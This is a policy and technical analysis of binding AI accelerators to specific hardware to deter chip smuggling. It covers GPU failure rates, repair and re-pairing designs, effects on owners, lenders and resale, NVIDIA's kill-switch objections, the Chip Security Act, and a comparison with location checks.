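Replacement becomes likely when a fault keeps returning. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) examines Delta, an American supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPUs can swap faulty memory rows for spare ones, and staff replace a GPU after repeated errors indicating that it has no spare rows left.

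Actual replacement rates are harder to find. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often in one Meta cluster as in another, but doesn't give the rate for either. Club386's *Nvidia GPU warranty claims rise sharply, costing the company $894M in 2025* puts claims below 1% of sales, but that figure covers all NVIDIA products, not just accelerators.

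Some generations of hardware fail much more often. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites research finding that the 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted about 2.8 years on average. The model takes the failure rate as roughly 30% a year.

| Hardware | What the rate counts | Yearly rate per 100 accelerators | Daily number among 100,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
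| Titan | GPU failures | about 30 | 82 |
| Lablup's B200 cluster | GPU error codes | 13 | 36 |
| Llama 3 training | GPU-related interruptions | 10 | 28 |
| Later Meta job | Accelerator faults, without and with all PCIe faults | 3.3–5.2 | 9–14 |

The Lablup rate is based on only ten events. For planning, we could assume that 5% of accelerators are replaced each year, or about 14 a day in a fleet of 100,000, which is at the top of the range for the later Meta job. That is probably cautious for a well-run modern fleet, since many of the faults in the Meta job would not need a new part, but it would be far too low for a fleet that failed as often as Titan did.

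For baseboards, the best evidence comes from IBM's Vela cluster. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of servers crashed each month on average, and 5% in the worst case. Failed baseboards were a primary cause. If a quarter of the crashes required a new baseboard, about 6% of baseboards would need replacing each year.

### What technicians swap

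*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system for diagnosing broken servers, each of which has more than 100 replaceable parts. If the system identifies a main processor as the likely fault, a technician first removes and reconnects it, then replaces it if that fails, and finally replaces the motherboard. The server goes through many hours of tests after each attempt, and the wait for a technician is usually even longer.

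Other operators describe a similar sequence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a software reboot, a power cycle and a handover to the vendor, followed by a test of 2 to 2.5 hours before the server returns to use. At IBM, the vendor fixes or replaces most failed baseboards, while IBM's own staff can replace ordinary memory. *SIGMA* (2025) found that the accelerator vendor's servicing schedule was the main limit on repair time in a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators.

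So that a large training job doesn't sit idle while this happens, operators move its work to a spare server and repair the broken one later. Top-tier cloud providers that have run clusters of 4,000 or more GPUs keep 2–6% of their servers as spares, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for every 60 in use, and IBM kept about 10%. Cui and colleagues projected that large systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures.

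Swapping in a whole spare server works well when accelerators are bound within a server, because each accelerator stays with its own baseboard and main processor. Re-pairing is needed only when a technician repairs the broken server with new parts. If accelerators are bound to a cluster, however, the spare server must already be enrolled in it.

An approval that takes a few minutes would hardly matter in a repair that takes hours or days, but a week's wait would matter more. With 14 accelerator replacements a day, a week's wait would leave about 96 servers out of use at any time. That is 0.8% of a fleet of 12,500, and a large part of a 2% spare pool.

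Technicians also swap parts to find out which one is broken, and the fault is often not in the most obvious part. When several GPUs were missing from a machine, Google's system recommended repairs to the PCIe connections in 76.3% of cases and to the GPUs themselves in only 8.5%, so a technician who began by swapping accelerators would often replace good ones. A re-pairing scheme should therefore offer a temporary pairing for tests. The manufacturer could sign a record that expires when the accelerator is next switched off and allows only a few hours of work.

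### How many working accelerators would be stranded?

Suppose 100,000 accelerators sit on 12,500 baseboards, eight to a board, and each is permanently bound to a security chip on its board. If 2% of the boards fail in a year, the 2,000 working accelerators on those 250 boards can never run again. At $30,000 each, the owner loses $60 million. If 6% of the boards fail, the owner loses 6,000 accelerators. The loss would be smaller if the vendor could repair some boards without replacing the security chip.

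Pairing the accelerators with one another avoids this dependence on the board, but the losses then depend heavily on how many must be present for a group to run. If all eight must be present and 5% fail in a year, about a third of the groups lose at least one member. Without re-pairing, that leaves about 29,000 working accelerators unable to run. Under the five-of-eight quorum rule, a group stops only after four failures, and the expected number of working accelerators unable to run is about 18. Both figures assume that accelerators fail independently.

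An owner could even accept a quorum rule with no re-pairing and let the set shrink as parts fail. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes how staff at Natick, Microsoft's underwater data centre, could not reach the sealed servers, so they left failed ones switched off and moved the work to others. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land.

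Accelerators on land would fail more often. At 5% a year, 23% would have failed after five years, and about 8% of the five-of-eight sets would have too few working members left to run. Larger sets would last longer. One with 256 accelerators and a simple majority rule would typically run for more than 13 years before half its members failed, although its computing power would fall steadily.

### Who could authorise a swap?

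Replacing failed parts is an unsolved problem for fixed sets. O'Gara and colleagues say it could be a "particular challenge" because large clusters regularly need new chips and network equipment. They leave open whether there is a secure way to change the list of permitted chips so that an owner can replace broken hardware, and whether changing such lists remotely would create a weakness that a moderately well-funded attacker could exploit.

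The four designs below are possible answers, not published specifications. They differ mainly in who can authorise a replacement and what happens if that authority, probably the manufacturer, becomes unavailable or loses control of its signing key.

| Design | Added downtime | Who has the power | Authority offline | Authority hacked | Authority gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker approves each swap | Minutes if automated, days if staff investigate | Maker | Swaps wait | Attacker can re-pair any accelerator | No more swaps |
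| Spares enrolled in advance | Almost none | Maker at enrolment, then owner | Swaps continue until spares run out | Attacker can enrol extra spares | Swaps end when spares run out |
| Limited offline permits | Almost none | Owner, up to the limit | Swaps continue until permits run out | Attacker can issue extra permits | Swaps end when permits run out |
| Surviving members and outside authority | Minutes to days | Owner's set and authority jointly | Swaps wait | Attacker also needs the survivors' approval | No more swaps |

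Accelerators that still have their partners, or enough of them for a quorum, keep running in every case.

#### Approval by the maker

If a technician moves an accelerator to a new baseboard, approval by the manufacturer could work as follows:

1. The accelerator's check fails. It starts just far enough to sign a request that contains its own identity and the new board's public key.
2. The technician sends the request to the manufacturer, from another computer if necessary.
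3. The manufacturer checks whether anyone has reported the accelerator stolen, whether the old board has failed, and how many swaps the owner has made recently.
4. If it approves, it signs a new pairing record with a higher version number, and the accelerator stops accepting the old one.

Apple's Repair Assistant also depends on the maker's servers, but a data centre could tolerate an outage better than someone with only one phone. At the 5% and 2% failure rates, if approvals stopped for 30 days, about 410 servers would be missing an accelerator and another 20 would have a failed baseboard, or about 3.5% of the fleet in total. An owner with a 6% spare pool could cover the loss, but one with 2% could not.

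A stolen signing key would be more serious, because it would work on every accelerator until the manufacturer revoked it. If each swap needed approval from any two of three organisations, a thief with one key could not approve a swap, and repairs could continue if one organisation closed.

#### Spares enrolled in advance

The manufacturer could sign pairing records for spare parts before the parts are needed. A spare accelerator's record would list all the baseboards it might be fitted to, and the accelerator would permanently bind to whichever one a technician chose. The data centre could then replace a part at night without contacting anyone.

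Ordinary spare pools would be too small to last for years without deliveries. They cover servers that will return from repair, whereas a dead accelerator uses up a spare permanently. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, a 5% pool would last about a year, and a 2% pool less than five months.

With regular deliveries, the pool of enrolled spares could be small. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company keeps enough standby machines to cover the 99th percentile of simultaneous failures. The same method works for enrolled spares. Suppose the manufacturer takes three days to replace each used spare, the time *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) uses as an illustration for a manual repair. About 41 replacements would be on their way at any moment, and 57 spares would be enough 99% of the time. A dishonest owner could then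 misuse at most a few dozen spares before the manufacturer could ask questions.

Knowing which servers are likely to fail would help, especially if each spare had to be enrolled with one particular server. Ma, Pei and colleagues found in *Don't Predict, Prioritize* (2026) that the timing of GPU failures is inherently hard to predict, but that servers can be ranked by risk. In use, the 5% of servers ranked riskiest had 64% of later failures. An owner with 12,500 servers could enrol dedicated spares for the riskiest 625 and request approval for replacements in the rest.

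#### Offline permits

A permit would let the owner make one swap without asking anyone. Permits suit isolated data centres, but their number and location must be chosen carefully. If every accelerator came with one permit, an owner of 100,000 accelerators could move each of them once, and smuggling a chip takes only one move.

Each server could instead have its own replacement permits. At a 5% annual failure rate, a server with eight accelerators would need two replacements in five years on average, and five permits would be enough for about 98% of servers. But the fleet would then have 62,500 permits for an expected 25,000 failures, leaving about 37,500 that a dishonest owner could misuse.

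A shared pool would need far fewer spare permits, because random differences between servers average out. About 5,200 permits a year, or 26,000 over five years, would cover the whole fleet's accelerators with 99% probability. The pool would need a tamper-resistant counter that the owner could neither copy nor reset. If the counter broke, no server could use a permit until the manufacturer replaced the counter.

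#### Approval by the surviving members and an authority

Under the last design, replacing a missing member of a set requires signatures from both the surviving members and an outside authority. A thief who had stolen the authority's key but only one accelerator could not give that accelerator new partners, because a majority of its old partners would also have to sign.

This gives honest owners more protection than approval by the maker alone. It does little against a dishonest owner, who controls the surviving members and can have them sign whatever request the protocol allows. Protection against that owner depends on what the authority checks.

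### Replacing a set piece by piece

If the members can admit newcomers without an authority's approval, an owner can use ordinary repairs to create a working set somewhere else. Suppose eight accelerators, A to H, run in Singapore under the five-of-eight rule. The owner also has eight smuggled accelerators, I to P, in Shenzhen. They have never been enrolled and will not run until a set admits them.

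1. The owner unplugs A and reports that it has failed. B to H admit I over a network link and put it on their lists in place of A.
2. The owner replaces B, C, D and E with J, K, L and M in the same way. Five of the eight members are now in Shenzhen, so they can run without the link.
3. The owner replaces F, G and H with N, O and P. The entire set is now in Shenzhen.

The accelerators left in Singapore still work. If the owner reconnects them, A to D can run again as long as E to H answer their challenges, because each of A to D has the list from just before its removal and at least five members of that list are present. Only four members of E's list are present, and even fewer for F to H. The owner would then have twelve running accelerators instead of the original eight.

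A signed approval from the authority would not solve this by itself, because each request looks like a normal repair. The authority would also have to limit how often repairs happen or confirm that the old accelerator is out of use.

#### Limits on the rate

The authority could allow each set two replacements a year. Moving a majority of a set's eight members would then take just over two years, and moving all eight would take just over three. About 0.8% of sets with honest operators, or 100 of 12,500, would have more than two failures in a year and need an exception.

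But across the fleet, this limit would allow 25,000 replacements a year when only about 5,000 accelerators fail. A separate limit of 5,200 for the whole fleet would be much tighter, but the owner could still cheat if the assumed failure rate were too high. If only 3.3% of accelerators failed, the owner could falsely report another 1,900 each year. With a limit of 10,000, based on the Llama 3 rate, the owner could falsely report 6,700. Better data on replacements would therefore improve enforcement.

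The authority should keep the count itself, because an isolated set would need a clock that the owner could not change. Otherwise, the owner could simply set the clock forward a year.

#### Proof that the old part is gone

A failed accelerator that still responds could blow a fuse that permanently prevents it from computing, then sign a statement that it had done so. The authority would approve the replacement only after receiving that statement. This would work for many partial failures, such as worn-out memory, but not for a chip that no longer responds, because it could not sign the statement.

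The owner could return those parts to the manufacturer. Warranty repairs already involve sending hardware back, so the extra work might be modest. The manufacturer would have to identify the chip itself, since anyone can move a label. To avoid days of downtime, it could approve the replacement provisionally for 30 days and make the approval permanent when the old part arrived. At 14 replacements a day, about 410 old parts would be outstanding at any time. An owner who cheated by keeping old parts could keep only about that many before the replacements stopped working.

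Destroying the part on site avoids shipping it but is harder to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from crushed silicon which chip was destroyed. The inspector would need to identify the chip before watching its destruction, perhaps from marks inside the package that the manufacturer recorded at the factory.

Reliable proof of retirement or return would remove most of the benefit of gradual replacement, because the owner would have to give up an accelerator already in the set for each smuggled one that joined it. The owner would gain little by giving up a working accelerator, and giving up a broken one would only provide a replacement through the repair system, not an extra accelerator. A rate limit would still be useful for parts that the owner cannot return, such as those lost in a fire, and it could be far below the total failure rate. A limit of 0.1% a year would allow 100 such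 cases in the fleet each year.

Requiring owners to return failed accelerators would not show where the replacements are. An owner could return a broken accelerator in Singapore and enrol a replacement in Shenzhen over a network link. With enough real failures, the set could still move abroad, only more slowly. To prevent that, the authority would need to check each replacement's location at enrolment, or the existing members of the set would need to time its replies to confirm that it was nearby.

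## Would owners, lenders, chip makers and lawmakers accept it?

An authority that approves repairs would also gain a say when owners sell accelerators or borrow against them. Most of the people affected would never smuggle anything, so they would judge binding by its drawbacks and benefits for them.

### Owners and resellers

For owners, the largest running cost could be false alarms. The earlier example had a fleet of 100,000 accelerators with ten false alarms a day. Assuming each accelerator earns $2 an hour, the owner loses about $58,000 a year if each false alarm idles one eight-accelerator server for an hour. If each one instead interrupts a training run on 16,000 accelerators for ten minutes, the owner loses about $19 million a year, or $195 per accelerator in the fleet.

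In return, the owner gets some protection from theft. But to recover $19 million a year, binding would have to prevent the theft of about 650 accelerators a year at $30,000 each, and a guarded data centre is unlikely to lose that many. An owner with small jobs and weak physical security might gain more than it loses.

Faster export approval would be a better incentive. In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells NVIDIA hardware in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the extra checks would slow business with customers who had already passed screening, but said the company would adopt NVIDIA's tracking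 tool if it helped get orders approved.

Owners might accept binding in return for faster approval. At $2 an hour, an owner loses up to about $1,440 in rent when an accelerator arrives a month late, which is more than seven years of the false-alarm cost above. The incentive only works if the government offers faster approval for bound chips but not for chips with location checks alone, which are easier to adopt.

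#### How long accelerators keep their value

In their accounts, companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. Amazon cut that period from six years to five for some of its servers from January 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened it to five and a half years for some of its own. These are accounting estimates for mixed fleets, so they don't show what a used accelerator will sell for. But the longer owners keep accelerators, the more re-pairing they would have to do. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, keeping 100,000 accelerators for six years instead of five means another 5,000 replacements.

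Binding's effect on resale depends on whether owners sell whole servers or separate parts. A server whose accelerators are bound to its baseboard or main processor will start for its next owner without anyone's permission, but a module sold separately will need permission to be re-paired with a new host. If *s* is the share of resale value that comes from separate parts, and *d* is the discount that buyers demand for a part that needs re-pairing, binding reduces total resale value by a fraction *s* × *d*.

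Suppose an owner retires 100,000 accelerators worth $5,000 each, or $500 million in total. If a tenth of that value comes from parts sold separately and binding halves their price, the owner loses $25 million. If half the value comes from such parts, the loss is $125 million. The discount on them might be only a few percent with a prompt and reliable re-pairing service, but it would be close to 100% if the manufacturer had closed that service.

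The share sold as parts probably varies a great deal with the type of server. An ordinary eight-accelerator server will fit in many data centres, so a reseller has good reason to keep it whole. Recyclers are more likely to take apart servers built for one cloud company, as they already do to recover processors and memory. The accelerators in a GB200 rack are soldered to boards that few buyers could use outside a similar rack, so binding each accelerator to its board would reduce the resale value only slightly.

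Even a buyer of a whole server would pay somewhat less if the next repair needed approval that an authority might refuse. The discount would grow as the server aged, because failures would become more likely and the manufacturer less willing to support old models. Refurbishers would suffer most, since much of their work is building one good machine from two broken ones. They would want bulk approvals and a way to read each part's status before buying it, which buyers of locked EPYC processors never had.

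### Lenders

Accelerators are expensive enough to serve as collateral. In August 2023, CoreWeave, an American company that rents out accelerators, announced a $2.3 billion loan secured by its NVIDIA hardware, and another of $7.5 billion the following May. In such a loan, the borrower usually places the accelerators and customer contracts in a separate company. Rent from customers repays the debt. If payments stop, the lender can take control of that company or sell its equipment.

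Binding matters little if the lender leaves the accelerators where they are and hires another operator to run them. The hardware they are bound to is still there, and the customers may keep paying. Binding matters more if the data centre has closed or the landlord wants the space back, because the lender then has to move the equipment. Whole servers would still work after the move if each accelerator were bound only to hardware in its own server. If the accelerators were bound to a cluster, the lender would have to sell the cluster as one lot or get the binding released.

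Accelerators are worth less as collateral if their release might come late or never. Suppose they would sell for $100 million today, their price falls by 3% a month, and approval takes three months. If there is also a one-in-ten chance of refusal, which would leave the lender with scrap, their expected value is 0.9 × 0.97³ × $100 million, or about $82 million. A lender that advances 70% of the collateral's value would offer $57 million instead of $70 million. The borrower would have to raise the other $13 million elsewhere, probably at a higher cost.

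These figures are invented, and real lenders also look closely at the borrower's customer contracts, so the effect on an actual loan might be smaller. The calculation shows that a small chance of outright refusal can cost about as much as a long wait, since each takes off roughly a tenth here. Before advancing the money, lenders would therefore want written conditions for release and a deadline for the authority's answer.

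Binding would appeal to lenders because a borrower could not quietly remove accelerators from the servers and sell them. Some American car lenders use a similar safeguard, a device that stops the engine from starting when the borrower misses payments. For binding to protect lenders in this way, they would need the right to object before the authority re-paired any accelerators.

Smugglers could also exploit a lender's release. A buyer could borrow from a front company, default on purpose, and let the "lender" claim the accelerators and send them abroad. The authority would therefore have to check each new recipient, whatever the reason for the transfer. A bank could accept that condition fairly easily if there were enough approved buyers.

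### A release that records the new owner

A sale of separate modules, or of servers from a bound cluster, could follow these steps:

1. The seller signs a request that lists the accelerators, their present partners, the buyer and the destination.
2. The authority checks for theft reports and lenders' claims, and screens the buyer and destination under the export rules.
3. It signs a release that only this buyer can use, and only within, say, 60 days.
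4. The buyer installs the accelerators and enrols them with their new partners. The authority then replaces the seller's name in its register.

The cryptography would take seconds, even for thousands of accelerators, but screening the buyer could take days or weeks. If the price of $100 million worth of equipment falls by 3% a month, each day of delay costs about $100,000. The seller can avoid some of this loss by applying while the accelerators are still in use, and a buyer who already has approval for similar hardware could skip most of the screening.

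The loss of privacy is harder to quantify. The register would show who owns which accelerators, how large each company's clusters are and when it is buying or selling. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to have that information. A company in financial trouble might not want its chip supplier to learn that it was selling equipment.

The pairing record on the chip need not include the owner's name, which can stay in the register. The manufacturer could keep the register and give the government a name only when there was evidence of diversion. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes a similar arrangement for location data, in which companies hold the data and notify the authorities of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Leaving the register with the manufacturer would satisfy American customers more easily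 than foreign ones, who might fear that a court could order it to disclose the whole register.

Sales of whole servers would also leave a serious gap in the register. If each accelerator is bound only to something inside its server, the server keeps working after it is sold whole, so neither buyer nor seller has a technical reason to report the sale. The authority might learn of it years later, when the new owner asked to replace a broken part. An innocent buyer could then discover that the server was stolen or had never had permission to leave Singapore. Buyers could check the register before paying, but the law would have to require sellers to report these sales.

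Sales of new hardware raise the same problem earlier. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), explained that an accelerator may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. If the factory had already enrolled the hardware as a whole, none of those sales would require a release. Enrolling it only when it reached the user would give the authority one useful checkpoint, but every reseller would need a way to test the hardware before then, such as the temporary pairings that repair technicians would use.

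### NVIDIA and foreign buyers

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator noted in its statement that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location tracking. It also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature.

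NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. In August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejects proposals for built-in controls that can disable an accelerator remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. Its main arguments are that hackers could take over such controls, that the controls would create a single point of failure, and that customers would lose trust in American technology, as they did in the 1990s with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip to which the US government held a spare key.

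NVIDIA contrasts these controls with optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's "remote wipe" feature. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner should not be driving.

Supporters of binding could reply that the check involves no remote control. It takes place between two components a few centimetres apart, and nobody outside the building has to know about it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an expert who argues similarly that having neighbouring systems confirm one another's presence is less intrusive than tracking, because it shows that the systems are still together but not where they are. Those systems would only report the result, however, whereas a bound accelerator would stop working if the check failed.

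The reply answers only some of NVIDIA's objections, including the one about remote commands. NVIDIA also objects to permanent controls that are built into the chip and that the owner cannot turn off, whether or not they use a network, and a binding check is such a control. It would not be secret, at least, because customers could know about it and agree to it when they bought the chip.

#### Is re-pairing a slow kill switch?

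The authority that approves re-pairing has more power than the reply suggests. It cannot stop an accelerator that still has its partner, but it can refuse to approve repairs, and the hardware would then gradually stop working as parts failed.

The table shows how many accelerators in a fleet would still be running after five years if they were bound to security chips on their baseboards and failures were independent. It again assumes that 5% of accelerators and between 2% and 6% of baseboards fail each year.

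| Owner's situation | 2% of baseboards fail yearly | 6% of baseboards fail yearly |
|---|---:|---:|
| No binding, parts available | about 100% | about 100% |
| No binding, no outside parts | 77% | 73% |
| Binding, all re-pairing refused | 70% | 57% |

The second row describes an owner whom the manufacturer has cut off but who can still move working modules from broken boards to good ones. Binding removes that option, and buying used parts from someone else doesn't help either. The owner would lose 7–11% of the fleet in the first year.

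A kill switch could idle the whole fleet in seconds, perhaps during a war. An authority that can only refuse to re-pair chips has far less leverage in a crisis, and the owner has time to look for other suppliers. A government planning to use the hardware for many years could still reasonably object, as it might to a fighter aircraft whose spare parts came from only one country.

Careless design could also let someone use re-pairing to shut down an accelerator remotely. In the approval procedure described earlier, an accelerator stops accepting its old pairing record when it receives a newer one. If the design allowed delivery over the network, the authority or a hacker with its signing key could send a record naming a partner that doesn't exist, and the accelerator would stop at its next check.

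The accelerator could require signatures from both the owner and the authority before it accepted a new record, so that neither could change the pairing alone. A smuggler who owned the accelerators would still need the authority's signature. But a lender could not rely on a bankrupt borrower to sign, so it would want the borrower's approval in advance, perhaps held by a third party until a default.

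Firmware updates remain a problem because a manufacturer that can change the binding check can also add a remote command to it. NVIDIA already has the key that signs firmware for its chips, so foreign buyers have to trust NVIDIA not to add such a command, with or without binding. A local check, unlike an expiring licence, would let them protect sensitive systems by keeping them off outside networks. Publishing the check's source code would also help if outsiders could confirm that the chip was running it.

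Probably none of this would have satisfied China's regulator in 2025. It summoned NVIDIA over a chip that the company said had no backdoor. The regulator cited American proposals to add controls as part of its evidence, so a law requiring binding would probably strengthen its case, even if the check were harmless. China was still objecting to new restrictions in July 2026, when it denounced a plan in Congress to put three chip-control bills into the annual defence act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

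NVIDIA now has less to lose in China. It has told investors not to expect revenue from the country, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter, according to Faisal. Buyers elsewhere matter more. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the fear that a surveillance requirement would drive foreign governments towards suppliers such as Huawei. The Action Fund argues that location checks would have the opposite effect, because a government that can verify where chips are can allow more exports to its allies. That argument applies less well to binding, because a successful check would not show which country the server was in.

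NVIDIA now requires foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. The wider programme also includes visits to customers' sites after delivery and a chief compliance officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board. Stanciuc describes it as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls. NVIDIA has therefore accepted compulsory reporting for some customers, but selling a chip that refuses to run would be a much larger step.

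### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. The bill would have required exported accelerators to carry "chip security mechanisms" and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives export certificates, regular location checks and authentication software as examples of such mechanisms. CSIS read the bill as leaving more invasive mechanisms for later study.

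The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the defence act, including its requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence act and leaders had not released its final text.

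Under a clause directly relevant to binding, as the Action Fund quotes it, the bill cannot be read as requiring mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing disables or limits a device outside a permitted area.

The clause lists kill switches and geofences only as examples, so it can cover binding even though binding is not a geofence or, in the usual sense, a kill switch. An accelerator that stops working in the wrong server has lost functionality, and one that slows down has lost capability. If the clause survives in the defence act, the Commerce Department could not use this law to require either kind of binding.

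The Action Fund goes further and says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors, but the words it quotes only limit what the government can demand under the bill. They do not stop a manufacturer from adding such a mechanism voluntarily. A manufacturer that did so would still have to consider state repair laws, especially Colorado's.

Binding that only reported a mismatch would fit the clause better, because the accelerator would keep working. It might even count as inventory monitoring, since it could show that a module had left its registered server. But it would not show which country the module was in, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter of the bill, wants to know that about every chip that leaves the United States.

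#### Foster's stricter proposal

From the start, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, wanted more than location tracking. In 2025 he told Reuters about plans for a bill that would make sure chips were where their export licences allowed and prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed.

The second part of Foster's proposal is the closest a lawmaker has come to proposing binding. Like binding, it involves a check at start-up and a chip that refuses to work if the check fails. But the check is for a valid licence rather than a particular board or server, so a licensed chip could move freely between machines, and an unlicensed one would fail even in its original host.

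Foster intends to return to the idea in 2027 with a bill to require operating licences for advanced accelerators, according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He is therefore willing to stop chips from starting, but has chosen to do it through licences, which a government can withhold even after a whole server has been smuggled. Binding could support such a bill, for example by making a licence valid in only one server, but it would add repair problems to a proposal that already faces opposition.

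#### Two accounts of feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that NVIDIA's representatives said, in effect, "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked for confirmation.

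The two accounts could both be true, since an association can doubt that a rule will work for every manufacturer and data centre while one member is confident about its own chips. But Foster's version looks more credible on the basic technology. NVIDIA had also said publicly that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop", according to the Action Fund, and Fleet Intelligence can now verify an accelerator's location.

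Both accounts are about location tracking, so neither shows whether binding is feasible. NVIDIA has not said whether it could provide the extra parts and services that binding needs.

### Competition from location checks and inspections

Any government money for binding could also go to location checks, for which a cost comparison now exists. CSET's researchers reviewed five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. They judged whether each one's results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed-signal ("ping-based") location checks met all four criteria.

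The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping-based checks still have serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

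That is a strong result for one comparison, but it depends on what the researchers allowed to vary, and Feldgoise says that no one can know how much smuggling location checks would deter. The result also doesn't apply directly to binding, which was not among the five methods and does not locate chips.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has estimated the cost of a ping-based system. According to Transformer, it put the firmware update at under $1 million and the 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 each per year. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, or $2.50 to $12.50 per accelerator if the system covered a million of them.

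The administrative cost of binding might be similar. If each approval took $100 of staff time, 5,000 replacements a year in a fleet of 100,000 would cost $5 per accelerator. But false alarms could cost the owner as much as $195 per accelerator, because a false refusal can stop a training run, while an error in a location check that only reports its result does not. To reduce that cost to about $10, binding's designers would need to make false refusals about 20 times rarer or ensure that a refusal never interrupted a large job.

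Location checks would also address more of the known smuggling than binding would, because much of it involved complete servers. Binding would catch as many smuggled chips per dollar only if undetected smuggling involved far more separate parts than the known cases do.

Timing is another disadvantage. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that policymakers could put in place within about a year. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adding a hardware change to all leading accelerators would take one to four years. A legislator who wants results before the next election, or before the next generation of chips ships, would have little reason to start with binding.
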